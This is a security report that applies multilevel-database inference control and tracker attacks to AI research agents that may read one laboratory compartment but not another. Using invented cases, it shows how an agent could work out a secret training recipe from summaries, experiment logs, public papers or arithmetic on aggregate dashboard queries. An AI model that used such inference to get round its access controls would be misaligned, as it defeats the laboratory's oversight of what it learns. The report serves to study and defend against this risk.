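# Inference control in multilevel secure databases and what it implies for AI research agents with partial access

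## Secrecy levels in databases and compartments in AI laboratories

Inference control is the branch of database security that deals with what people can work out from answers they are allowed to see. A database can withhold a secret figure from a user and still reveal it, because the user can work it out from other figures that are open to them and harmless on their own. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers studied when this happens, which defenses work, and how much those defenses hinder honest users. They worked mainly on two kinds of system. A multilevel secure (MLS) database labels items by secrecy and shows users only what their clearance covers. A statistical database answers questions about groups of records but does not show single records.

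AI laboratories now face a similar question. They keep some training methods secret from outsiders and may want to keep them from some of their own staff. A growing share of their work passes through research agents, which are AI systems that read a laboratory's files, run experiments and write code or reports with limited supervision. A laboratory therefore needs to know what an agent that may read one part of the research can work out about the parts it may not read. The database results are relevant, but researchers proved them for much more orderly systems, and each result depends on premises that may not hold in a laboratory.

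### Clearances, labels and compartments

Governments sort documents by the harm that disclosure would do. In American practice the ladder runs from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. A document carries its rung as a label, and a person holds a clearance up to some rung. Once people with different clearances began to share one computer, the machine had to do the work of the guard at the filing cabinet. In the early 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that did research for the US Air Force, turned the guard's job into a mathematical model. Two rules carry most of it:

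- **No read up.** A program acting for a user may read an item only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the item's label.
- **No write down.** A program may write to an item only if the item's label is at least as high as the level at which the program is working.

The ban on writing down, meaning to a lower secrecy level, prevents leaks through copying. *Data Security*, a 1979 survey by the computer scientists Denning and Denning, gives the example of Smith, who has no access to a file and gets his confederate Jones, who does, to copy it for him. Smith reads only the copy, so a rule that restricts only reading would not stop him. A hidden routine in a program that Jones runs in good faith could make the same copy without his help. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, neither Jones nor the program can write the copy anywhere that Smith can read. The ban also stops a general working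 at the Secret level from writing anything to an unclassified file. To write an unclassified memo, he has to log in at the unclassified level, where he cannot read his secret files.

Secrecy levels alone are too coarse, because a person with a Top Secret clearance should not be able to read about every Top Secret program. Information is therefore also divided into compartments, each closed to everyone without a specific need for it, whatever their clearance. A full label is a pair (L, C), where L is the secrecy level and C is a set of compartments. One label (L₁, C₁) *dominates* another (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ contains every compartment in C₂. A user may read an item if the user's label dominates the item's, and may write to it if the item's label dominates the user's. For some pairs of labels, neither dominates the other. For example, someone who holds (Top Secret, {A}) cannot read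 an item marked (Secret, {B}), despite having the higher level, and someone who holds (Secret, {B}) cannot read the Top Secret material in A. Two research teams of equal standing that cannot read each other's files are in the same position.

An MLS database applies such labels to tables, rows, columns or even single entries, so two users who type the same request can get different answers. In one method that Denning and Denning describe, the user's request is a logical formula C, such as "professors who are women, or anyone earning at least $20,000". The system looks up a second formula R, which states the restrictions on that user, and runs "C and R" instead of C.

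A statistical database, such as one run by a hospital or a census office, lets outsiders without a clearance ask for counts, sums and averages over records they may not see individually. The answers are computed from confidential values, but the system tries to hide any one person's contribution. Denning and Denning imagine a reporter who asks a medical information system a series of questions and deduces from the replies that a candidate for the Senate once took drugs for depression. They concluded in 1979 that such data banks "are much less secure than most people believe".

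### Why checking each access is not enough

In an invented example, a weapons plant has a multilevel secure (MLS) database. An unclassified table lists each engineer's office, because the mailroom needs it. Another unclassified table lists the project that pays for each office, because the accountants need it. The project each engineer works on is Secret.

| Engineer | Office | | Office | Paid for by |
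|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 14 | | 14 | Heron |
| Okafor | 15 | | 15 | Heron, Plover |

A clerk without any clearance looks up Ruiz, then looks up office 14. Both reads pass the no-read-up test and the clerk writes nothing at all, yet he now knows that Ruiz works on Heron. The joining took place in his head, where no access rule reaches. For Okafor he gets only as far as two candidates, which is less than the secret but a good deal more than he had before. The pair of tables is an inference channel, a way to derive a withheld item from items one may see, with or without outside knowledge. (Aggregation, in which a collection is more sensitive than any of its members, is a separate trouble.)

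Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and changes only by steps that obey the rules. Their theorem defines "secure" by who has access to which items, so the plant's database is secure in that sense even while the clerk infers a Secret fact from items he is allowed to read.

Denning and Denning made the same distinction when they sorted internal safeguards into four kinds. Access controls decide who may read or change which data. Flow controls stop a value from moving to where the wrong person can read it. Inference controls, which they discuss for statistical databases, stop people from deducing confidential values from permitted answers, and encryption protects data that someone intercepts or steals. They wrote that access controls rest on three assumptions: the system identifies its users correctly, nobody gets in by stealing tapes or tapping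 wires, and the list of privileges is itself well protected. All three can hold at the weapons plant while the clerk still makes his deduction. In principle, an access rule can also depend on what the user has already read, and such a rule could refuse the clerk his second lookup. Denning and Denning mention such rules but say they can be very difficult to implement.

### What a laboratory wants to keep

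An AI company's best-known secret is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are large files that a company can secure on a few servers, but its methods are harder to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study by the American research organization RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. This includes model architectures, training recipes, methods applied after the main training run, and tricks that make a finished model run faster or answer better. It excludes the weights themselves, raw datasets, computing power, and whatever is already public.

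Such know-how is valuable. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who takes a weight file has only that one model, whereas a stolen training method can be used in every later model if he has the chips, data and engineers.

The study makes compartmentalization its central principle because the same insight may exist in code, an internal document, a message thread and the memories of several people. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that even an idea on the scale of the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models rely on, could be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Valuable insights do not seem to be much easier or harder to defend than others. A laboratory cannot rely on securing one place, but it can divide its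 knowledge so that a single breach exposes only part of it and few people hold the whole.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an insight might get out and define five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a grade of attacker. ISL1 should stop amateurs, and ISL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. ISL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees, ISL4 the standard operations of leading state agencies, and ISL5 the most capable states' few top-priority operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The scheme describes what protection against a given attacker would probably take, but not which insights deserve it. It is informed opinion rather than measurement, based on interviews, a reading of the literature, and the judgment of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025.

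### ALPINE and SUMMIT

The study illustrates the levels with one request at an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training-process team has a recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings, that lets the company train a model to a given capability with substantially less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen's data curation team is deciding which data to prioritize next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the composition of the training data.

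With no compartments, an employee asks a colleague for the recipe over Slack. He pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of employees can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its traffic and verifies everyone's identity, but any logged-in employee can open any repository, so she can still read the whole recipe. At ISL2 she can't, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who decides that she needs only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Only habit and managerial discipline enforce this boundary.

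ISL3 makes this arrangement formal. The recipe now belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team belongs to another, SUMMIT. Staff sign a nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, and software enforces the access lists. Dr. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. Instead, the compartment's owner authorizes a transfer, and a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitized summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with data composition, without naming its techniques or settings. The summary is sent through a logged channel, where the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

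At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, two ALPINE people must approve the request, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it turned up elsewhere. The operating system also tags any document she writes that draws on the summary. At ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and she does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through clerks who may see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it is handed over on a removable drive with two people present.

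The procedure around the summary gets stricter from ISL2 to ISL5, but the summary itself changes little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL3, an attacker who takes over all of SUMMIT gets a description of how the recipe responds to data, but not the recipe. At ISL4 and ISL5, they write, such an attacker learns nothing about ALPINE. That cannot be literally true, because SUMMIT now has the summary, which is about ALPINE. How much the summary gives away depends on what its reader can add to it. The scenario has no step that measures this, so the people who write and review the summary have to judge it. Dr. Chen is therefore in the same position as the clerk at the weapons plant, despite the stronger security. The alerts at ISL3 would catch someone who collects material from many compartments, but not someone who draws a clever inference from one approved summary.

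### What research agents do and see in 2026

The RAND study discusses AI systems inside the laboratory only briefly. It warns that internal tools, such as coding assistants with broad access to the codebase, might inadvertently show compartmented information to people who are not authorized to see it, and reports that security staff at leading AI companies regard this as a growing concern. The study treats the AI system as a channel through which information can leak from documents to people, but the figures for 2026 suggest that AI systems are also becoming readers of those documents.

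Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth step above zero on a five-step scale from the research institute Epoch AI, at which the system completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at that step or the one below it, where people and AI collaborate, and no measured part was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. These figures are self-reported and drawn from Anthropic's internal messages and documents.

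An outside check followed on November 5. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic between August and October. It estimated that the company was developing models 1.9 times as fast as a year before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that share highly uncertain. It also found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, so a researcher like Dr. Chen usually still does the research, with an agent doing much of her reading.

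Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post of May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that this level of access is now routine. The post also describes staff discussing a working attack prompt on Slack until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. In RAND's version without compartments, the recipe also ends up on Slack.

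Code in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects, is no better divided. In July 2026 researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the company's monorepo through that employee's setup for the coding agent Codex. They stopped without reading the source. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that GitHub, the service that hosts the repository, grants read permission for a whole repository and not for separate directories within it. GitHub can restrict what an identity changes or merges, but those controls do not limit what it can see. An agent with that kind of access is in Dr. Chen's position at ISL1. To put it in her position at ISL3, the laboratory would first have to split the repository or enforce reading rights some other way.

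### The agent in Dr. Chen's place

Suppose a research agent takes over Dr. Chen's task. This variation is the report's own, not RAND's. The agent may read everything in SUMMIT and train small models there to test data. It has the sanitized summary but never opens an ALPINE file. In this example, the summary states how much computing power the recipe saves on each of several mixtures of web text, code and mathematics.

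Like Dr. Chen, the agent has outside knowledge that came from neither compartment, because its model absorbed a large part of the published research on training methods. It could take a published technique, train small models on the same mixtures, and check whether the savings rise and fall as they do in the summary. Techniques that fit would remain as candidate ingredients of the recipe. A human researcher could do the same, but more slowly. The agent could also learn about the recipe without being told to look for it. Its job is to choose data that will suit the recipe, and the better it predicts how the recipe will respond, the more it has in effect learned about it. This route is possible but has not been observed. It may not work, because small models may respond differently from large ones, and several quite different recipes may produce the same pattern of savings.

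Some of RAND's measures work differently when the reader is an agent. A nondisclosure agreement does not bind an agent, but an agent's work is far easier to record than a person's thoughts. Mint reports that every action of Anthropic's agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect. ISL2 already asks laboratories to control the use of algorithmic insights as training data. This control matters more here than it may seem to, because an agent whose model was trained on ALPINE documents could bring the recipe into SUMMIT without opening a forbidden file.

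Anthropic has already had to produce a sanitized summary. It redacted METR's report before publication and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. He said that sharing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The public got the size of the speedup and a rough breakdown of its causes, much as SUMMIT gets the recipe's savings without the recipe. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

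The table below pairs terms from database research with their counterparts in the laboratory. The match is loosest for the term "secret". In a database, the secret is usually a stored value, and a guess at it is either right or wrong. In a laboratory, it may be a recipe, and even a half-right version can save a competitor a great deal of money. An agent might also work out the recipe from public research alone.

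| Term | In the database | In the laboratory | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A person with a clearance, or a program acting for one | The research agent with access to SUMMIT | Many copies of the agent can run at once and share notes |
| Query | A request for items, or for a total over a group of records | Opening a file, sending a question to ALPINE, or running an experiment | An experiment produces facts that nobody had stored |
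| Record | A row about one person or thing | A document, a setting or the log of one training run in ALPINE | The material has no fixed list of fields |
| Secret | An item above the user's clearance, or one person's value | The ALPINE recipe | An approximate version is already valuable |
| Outside knowledge | Whatever the user knows that did not come from the protected system | What the agent's model absorbed in training, and published research | Nobody can write out a full list of it |

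## What counts as inference and what counts as aggregation

The clerk at the weapons plant pieced together a Secret fact from two open tables. This is inference, because the fact follows from the tables, and no ruling by the plant's security officer can change that. Suppose the officer also lets anyone look up one engineer's office but requires a clearance to see the full list. The list is sensitive because the officer decided it is, which makes this a case of aggregation. Database researchers often treated the two as one problem, and their definitions of "inference" and "aggregation" overlap, since in both cases harmless pieces make up a sensitive whole.

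### Names, ranks and salaries

The standard example of inference uses a personnel database with three tables. Anyone can read the table of names and ranks and the table of ranks and salaries, but the table of names and salaries is Secret. The entries below are invented.

| Name | Rank | | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Captain | | Captain | $84,000 |
| Brandt | Major | | Major | $97,000 |
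| Castillo | Captain | | | |

A user without a clearance looks up Adeyemi and finds that she is a captain. He then looks up captains and finds that they earn $84,000. He now knows her salary without having queried the Secret table.

This works because every rank has exactly one salary. Database researchers call such a regularity a functional dependency. Column X determines column Y if any two rows with the same X also have the same Y. Name determines rank and rank determines salary, so name determines salary. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, showed that labels that ignore such regularities let users infer data they are not cleared for. In one of their examples, the user only needs to know that every warship carries the same set of weapons.

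*NCSC Technical Report 005*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives a general definition of an inference problem by the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer. Let V be the set of all facts that a user may read. V is *inferentially closed* if it contains every fact that the user can infer from facts in V. An inference problem exists if V is not closed. In the example, V is not closed because it contains (Adeyemi, captain) and (captain, $84,000) but not (Adeyemi, $84,000), which the user can infer from them.

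*The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* (Chen, 2005) defines an inference channel as the minimum set of data needed for the deduction. Here that means both lookups, so blocking either one stops the user.

A secret can also be lost without inference. If the system displays a Secret value to the user, he has nothing to work out, and Ashby and colleagues call this direct disclosure. In Denning and Denning's example, the leak needed somebody with access to the secret, Jones, to copy a file for Smith, whereas the user who works out Adeyemi's salary needs no help from anyone.

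### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

Goguen and Meseguer did not specify which kinds of reasoning count as inference. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI International graded inference channels by how strong an argument the user can build (in Burns 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, from a 1991 workshop).

A channel is *deductive* if the secret follows by strict logic from facts the user is allowed to read. Garvey and colleagues called such channels "logical" in 1991, and the term "deductive" came later. The user makes no assumptions, so every premise must be in the database. Adeyemi's salary leaks this way if the rank table lists only one salary per rank.

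A channel is *abductive* if what the user may read, T, does not prove the secret, Q, on its own but does when the user adds plausible assumptions, A. In an example from Garvey and colleagues, a database starts with a sensible design. One open table lists names and addresses by employee number, another lists salaries by a separate salary number, and only a Secret table matches the two numbers. Then somebody adds each employee's start date to the salary table. A colleague who remembers the day Adeyemi started can look for salaries with that date. If one row matches, he has her salary, and if three match, he has three candidates. He has to assume that he knows the date and that few people share it.

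By this standard, the clerk at the weapons plant also used an abductive channel, because he assumed that engineers work on the project that pays for their office. That assumption is not in either of his tables.

Garvey and colleagues considered abductive channels much more serious than deductive ones, because most inferences draw on something that an ordinary user knows and the database does not contain. It is difficult to decide which assumptions to allow, since anyone can "prove" a secret by assuming it. They ruled out any assumption that is itself a secret in the database. The database's security manager would have to judge whether users are likely to know each of the remaining assumptions.

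A channel is *probabilistic* if the user can infer the secret with more confidence than the owner is willing to accept. Suppose a flight's destination is secret, but the aircraft's range, payload and departure field are not. Together, these facts rule out most airports, and knowing which of the remaining airports can handle the aircraft narrows the choice further. The owner has to consider how likely the user is to know such facts and how strongly they point to the secret.

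The acceptable limit is a matter of choice. Sushil Jajodia, also writing in Burns, describes a plane whose destination is Secret but can be partly inferred from the fuel it needs. If many destinations require the same amount of fuel, the owner may reasonably show that figure to the fueling crew, because the alternative is to clear the whole crew for Secret.

Dorothy Denning, one of the two authors of the 1979 survey, and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure for such hints in 1986:

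INFER(x ⇒ y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the secret y before the user sees x, and Hₓ(y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the plane could be bound for any of 16 airports, all equally likely. Finding the right one takes four yes-or-no questions, so H(y) is 4. If range and payload narrow the list to four airports, two questions remain, so Hₓ(y) is 2 and INFER is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. INFER ranges from 0, when x reveals nothing about y, to 1, when x reveals y completely, as in Adeyemi's case.

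Denning and Morgenstern pointed out two drawbacks of their measure, and Ashby and colleagues repeat them. Hₓ(y) is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine for a real database. The measure also doesn't account for the effort an inference takes. An encrypted message scores 1 because a reader could in principle try every key, even though nobody could finish in practice. Garvey and colleagues considered later work along these lines theoretically appealing but impractical to implement.

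### The agency telephone book

The standard example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. The complete book is secret, even though each entry is harmless and a caller with a good reason can get any one number from the operator.

Ashby and colleagues use the term aggregation for cases where the owner of some data explicitly considers a collection more sensitive than its individual items. T. Y. Lin expressed the idea using labels. Let L(S) be the label that the owner gives to a collection S, and let M be the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its members. S is a sensitive aggregate if L(S) is strictly higher than M. For the telephone book, M is Unclassified and L(S) might be Secret. Nobody can calculate L(S) from the entries, because it records the owner's decision. If the owner has made no rule about a collection, it is not a sensitive aggregate.

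Owners find it hard to say where the sensitive collection begins. Vicky Ashby, who examined many military classification guides, told the 1991 workshop that in some army systems a set of more than five records was Secret, while a smaller set was Unclassified. Under such a rule, a user can ask for four records today and four more tomorrow, which together exceed the limit of five. According to Lunt's summary of the discussion, some participants felt that what a reader could infer from the records needed protection, rather than the set of records itself.

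The same doubt applies to the telephone book. The agency may want to hide its total staff, the size of each office, the identity of certain employees or their special skills. Ashby and colleagues write that it has to decide which before it makes a rule, because a reader can still get a good idea of the total staff from a book with one office left out, whereas ten entries may be enough to reveal the full strength of a small office. An army that keeps its list of units secret has a similar problem. The combat units on the list show its fighting strength, but a reader might be able to estimate that from the communications units alone.

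### Labelling mistakes and unnamed secrets

In a 1989 paper, *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*, Lunt argued that many supposed aggregation problems are really inference problems or labelling mistakes.

Labelling mistakes are the easier of the two to repair. Suppose that a list of employees' names is open, a list of salaries is open, and the combined list is Secret. The combined list contains a fact that neither open list contains, namely who earns what, and the designer can label that fact separately by storing the pairing in its own Secret table. Ashby and colleagues call this case *data association*, credit the remedy to Denning and Lunt, and consider the problem solved. But Lunt pointed out that a reader can still match the open lists line by line if both are in the same order.

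Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, reports a smaller example from a May 1989 workshop. The number 17.3 is not secret on its own but may be secret as the yield of a particular weapon. The participants concluded that they had to know what makes an item secret before they could protect it.

The telephone book is a case of *cardinal aggregation*, in which the sensitive whole consists of many items of the same kind. The inference half of Lunt's argument applies here if the agency wants to hide the size of its staff, because a reader can count the entries, which makes the book an inference channel. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) therefore argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that it should be possible to name the specific secrets that too large a release would endanger.

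Once the owner of a collection has decided what to keep secret, they must still decide how much of the collection is safe to release. Ashby and colleagues imagine a technology company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. One employee's degree subject is harmless, but the degree subjects of the entire staff might reveal the technologies. The company could set the limit at ten employees, ten percent of them, or everyone on one project. In 1996 there was still no effective way to enforce such limits. Some researchers thought the rules themselves were fundamentally unsound, and Ashby and colleagues cite Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory for this view. Owners adopt the rules anyway because people need the individual items to do their work. For example, an agency could avoid the problem by making every telephone number secret, but that would make it hard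 for staff to call anyone.

Researchers also disagreed about how inference and aggregation are related. In 1991 Jajodia treated aggregation and data association as parts of the inference problem. The 1996 report, whose first version he wrote with Ashby, separates them. It treats inference as a vulnerability, because users can deduce what they are not supposed to know, and aggregation as a class of rules that owners adopt, often to make inference harder. The 1996 distinction is more useful because it lets us ask whether a rule closes the channel it is meant to close. For example, the army's five-record rule does not stop a user who makes repeated requests if it is applied to each request separately.

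### Four laboratory cases

Four invented cases can test these definitions on the research agent that may read everything in SUMMIT, the data team's compartment, but nothing in ALPINE, which holds the training recipe. The definitions fit a laboratory at ISL3 or above, where each compartment has a formal access list. Ashby and colleagues note that work on inference had dealt only with formally classified information, not with informal need-to-know. At ISL2, informal need-to-know is all that separates the teams.

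Suppose an engineer with access to both compartments pastes the recipe into a planning note in SUMMIT, and the agent reads it. This is direct disclosure caused by a labelling mistake, not inference or aggregation. The laboratory has to remove the passage or move the note into ALPINE. If the engineer pasted only one number, without saying what it was for, the case would resemble the 17.3 example, because the agent would have to connect the number with the recipe before it learned anything secret.

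In the second case, no single file reveals the recipe. The data team needs to know where its data went, so a schedule in SUMMIT shows that training run 212 used the ALPINE recipe unchanged. The team also uses the run's settings to trace faulty data, so a debugging file lists all of them. Together the two files entail the recipe, which makes this inference through a deductive channel. The run number links the files just as rank links names to salaries.

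The laboratory could treat the pairing of "run 212" with "ALPINE recipe" as itself a secret and move the schedule into ALPINE. This data-association rule would stop the deduction, but it would protect less than it does in a personnel database, where a salary is of little use to a snoop without a name. A complete list of good settings is useful even to a reader who does not know its source.

Now suppose that SUMMIT contains hundreds of logs from experiments with the recipe. They record how well it worked on different data but not what it consists of. The agent begins with 32 equally likely candidate recipes, and each informative log rules out half of those that remain. H(y) is 5, so INFER is 0.2 after one such log, 0.6 after three and 1 after five. This is inference through a probabilistic channel, at least until the fifth log identifies the recipe. The laboratory might respond with a cardinal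 aggregation rule, such as a limit of 50 logs per agent. That limit would work poorly, because 50 logs from nearly identical experiments may reveal little more than one, while five well-chosen logs are enough to identify the recipe.

Even the INFER score could mislead the laboratory, because in practice nobody has a complete list of candidate recipes, and the score measures only progress toward identifying the exact one. If the first log leaves 16 candidates that all share the ingredient responsible for most of the savings, the score is only 0.2, but the agent already has most of what a competitor would want.

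In the fourth case, the agent uses nothing from SUMMIT. It works out the ALPINE recipe itself by reading published papers and trying combinations of techniques. Whether this is an inference problem depends on the definition. In 1986 Denning described an inference problem as an overlap between what a user knows and what the database hides from him, and she counted knowledge from outside the database. The agent's discovery fits that description. But she and many others also adopted a closed-world assumption, under which both the premises and the conclusion of an inference must be in the database. This assumption excludes the agent's discovery because its premises are in public papers.

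A laboratory deciding what to put in SUMMIT can sensibly count this case as neither inference nor aggregation. The agent would have found the recipe even if SUMMIT had been empty, so no file there was part of an inference channel. The case isn't aggregation either, because the laboratory has made no rule about the published papers as a collection and could not enforce one.

The agent in this case has the technique but does not know that ALPINE uses it, which is a separate secret. If the agent checks its invention against the sanitized summary, it is drawing an inference from SUMMIT, and the laboratory is responsible for supplying the summary.

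Reinvention sets the baseline for judging a compartment. Suppose public papers alone narrow the 32 candidates to four. An agent that then finds the recipe with the help of SUMMIT has learned only two of the five bits from the laboratory's files. At most, the boundary around ALPINE can keep an agent in SUMMIT from learning more about the recipe than an equally capable agent could learn from public sources, but it cannot prevent reinvention.

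A laboratory could estimate the difference by running copies of the same agent with and without access to SUMMIT and comparing how often they work out the recipe. If eight copies in ten succeed either way, restricting SUMMIT further would hinder the data team and protect very little. The comparison would be worthless if the agent's model had been trained on ALPINE documents, because the copies without access would not be working from public papers alone. The result would also apply only to that model and the papers available at the time, since no general guarantee can cover everything a user might know from outside.

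## How tracker attacks recover a hidden value from permitted totals

Users can sometimes work out a secret value by arithmetic, with very little outside knowledge. The clearest cases come from statistical databases, where users may see totals but not single records. Refusing questions about very small groups does not keep these records confidential, although many designers in the 1970s believed it would. Researchers showed that a user can add other records to a forbidden group until the system answers, then subtract the total for the added records. They called the added records a tracker.

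### Refusing very small and very large groups

Suppose that ALPINE keeps a table of the twelve techniques in its training recipe and the benchmark points that each one adds. The data team's research agent in SUMMIT may not see this table. It may use a dashboard, because the data team needs to know which kinds of change pay off. The dashboard has one filter for when a technique acts and another for what it changes. The agent can combine filters with AND, OR and NOT, and the dashboard returns the number of matching techniques and the sum of their gains. All the entries are invented. (An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.)

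| Technique | When it acts | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main training run | Optimizer | 1.2 |
| 2 | Main training run | Optimizer | 0.8 |
| 3 | Main training run | Architecture | 2.1 |
| 4 | Main training run | Architecture | 0.5 |
| 5 | Main training run | Architecture | 1.6 |
| 6 | Main training run | Data | 0.9 |
| 7 | Main training run | Data | 1.4 |
| 8 | Afterwards | Optimizer | 3.7 |
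| 9 | Afterwards | Architecture | 0.6 |
| 10 | Afterwards | Architecture | 0.7 |
| 11 | Afterwards | Data | 1.1 |
| 12 | Afterwards | Data | 0.4 |

Technique 8 is the only optimizer change that acts after the main run. If the dashboard allowed every query, the agent could filter for "optimizer AND afterwards", see that only one technique matches, and read off its gain.

Query-set-size control is meant to prevent this. The database owner chooses a number k, and the system answers only queries that select at least k and at most n − k of the n records. With n = 12 and k = 2, the dashboard answers queries about groups of 2 to 10 techniques.

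Without the upper limit, the agent could ask for the total of all twelve techniques, which is 15.0, and the total of all except technique 8, which is 11.3. The second total reveals little by itself about any one of its eleven records, but subtracting it from the first gives technique 8's value, 3.7.

The two filters can select 63 different groups. With k = 2, the dashboard refuses only three: technique 8 alone, the other eleven, and all twelve.

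### The individual tracker

Schlörer (1975), in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, described an attack that these limits do not stop. The user must already know enough about a person to single out that person's record. He splits this description into two parts, A and B, so that only the target satisfies both. His tracker T is the set of records that satisfy A but not B. If A and T are both large enough for the system to answer, then

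q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where C is the target's record and q is a count or a sum.

For technique 8, A is "optimizer" and B is "afterwards". The dashboard shows a total gain of 5.7 for the three optimizer techniques and 2.0 for the two that do not act afterwards. The counts differ by one, so technique 8 is the only optimizer technique that acts afterwards, and its gain is the difference between the totals, 3.7.

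Schlörer worked with counts, so his user had to guess a value and test it. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses an invented university payroll to show how using sums differs from using counts. A user who guesses that a certain professor earns $25,000 gets a count of 0, and one who guesses $15,000 gets a count of 1, confirming the guess. Subtracting one sum from another, a method the paper credits to Palme, gives the $15,000 salary without guessing.

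If A and T are too small, the user can add the same irrelevant records to both, which cancel out in the subtraction. Schlörer's attack needs a query language with AND and either OR or NOT, but removing operators would not protect technique 8. The filter has only two settings, "main training run" and "afterwards", so the agent can select "optimizer AND main training run" instead of "optimizer AND NOT afterwards".

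The individual tracker is limited because the user needs a new one for every target and may learn nothing if he cannot single the target out. In the payroll example, a user who knows only that the professor is a woman in the computer science department finds two such women. He can learn that one of them earns $15,000, but not which one.

### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues removed the need for a new tracker each time. A *general tracker* is any set T that the user can select and that has at least 2k and at most n − 2k records. The user first works out the total for the whole database, Q, which the system will not give directly:

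Q = q(T) + q(not T)

He can then recover the total for any group C that is too small to ask about:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

Each record in C is in both padded groups, and every other record is in exactly one. Adding the two totals therefore counts every record once and the records in C a second time, so subtracting Q leaves the total for C.

The size limits on T ensure that the system answers queries about the padded groups. Each padded group contains all of T or all of the records outside T, so it has at least 2k records. Neither T nor its complement has more than n − 2k records, and C adds fewer than k, so each padded group has fewer than n − k.

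With n = 12 and k = 2, a general tracker must match between 4 and 8 techniques, so the seven that act in the main run can serve as one.

| Group the agent selects | Techniques | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| T: main training run | 7 | 8.5 |
| Not T: afterwards | 5 | 6.5 |
| C or T: main training run, or a later optimizer change | 8 | 12.2 |
| C or not T: afterwards, or a later optimizer change | 5 | 6.5 |

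The first two rows give Q = 8.5 + 6.5 = 15.0. The gain of technique 8 is then 12.2 + 6.5 − 15.0 = 3.7. The same calculation with counts, 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, confirms that C has one member.

The last row repeats the second because technique 8 is outside T. An agent that knew this could skip the last query and subtract 8.5 from 12.2. The full formula also works when the agent does not know whether its target is in T, or when the target is a group with some members in T and some outside it.

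A similar formula handles groups that are too large:

q(C) = 2Q − q(not C or T) − q(not C or not T)

For the eleven techniques other than technique 8, it gives 30.0 − 12.2 − 6.5 = 11.3. The agent can reuse the same T for every forbidden group, but it cannot separate techniques that the filters treat alike. For example, it can learn that techniques 1 and 2 together add 2.0 points, but not how much each adds.

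### When a tracker exists and how easy it is to find

A general tracker cannot exist if k is greater than n/4, because no number is then both at least 2k and at most n − 2k. Denning and colleagues proved that one must exist if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that the query language can distinguish. The dashboard meets both conditions because it has twelve techniques in six classes, and the conditions require only eight techniques and five classes.

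With fewer classes, whether a tracker exists depends on their sizes. In an example from *The Tracker*, eight records fall into classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and k is 2. A tracker must contain exactly four records, and no combination of these classes adds up to four. If the records instead fell into two classes of four, either class would be a tracker.

The conditions that allow a tracker also make a database useful, because researchers want records that differ in many ways, and such records form many classes.

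Finding a tracker usually takes little effort. Of the 63 groups the dashboard's filters can select, 42 (two thirds) have between 4 and 8 members, which makes them general trackers. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's result that often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are trackers if all the values in a category are equally common. A user can therefore expect to find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues had no definitive study of real databases in 1979, but *Cryptography and Data Security* (Denning, 1982) reports an experiment on a medical database in which one or two queries were often enough to find a tracker.

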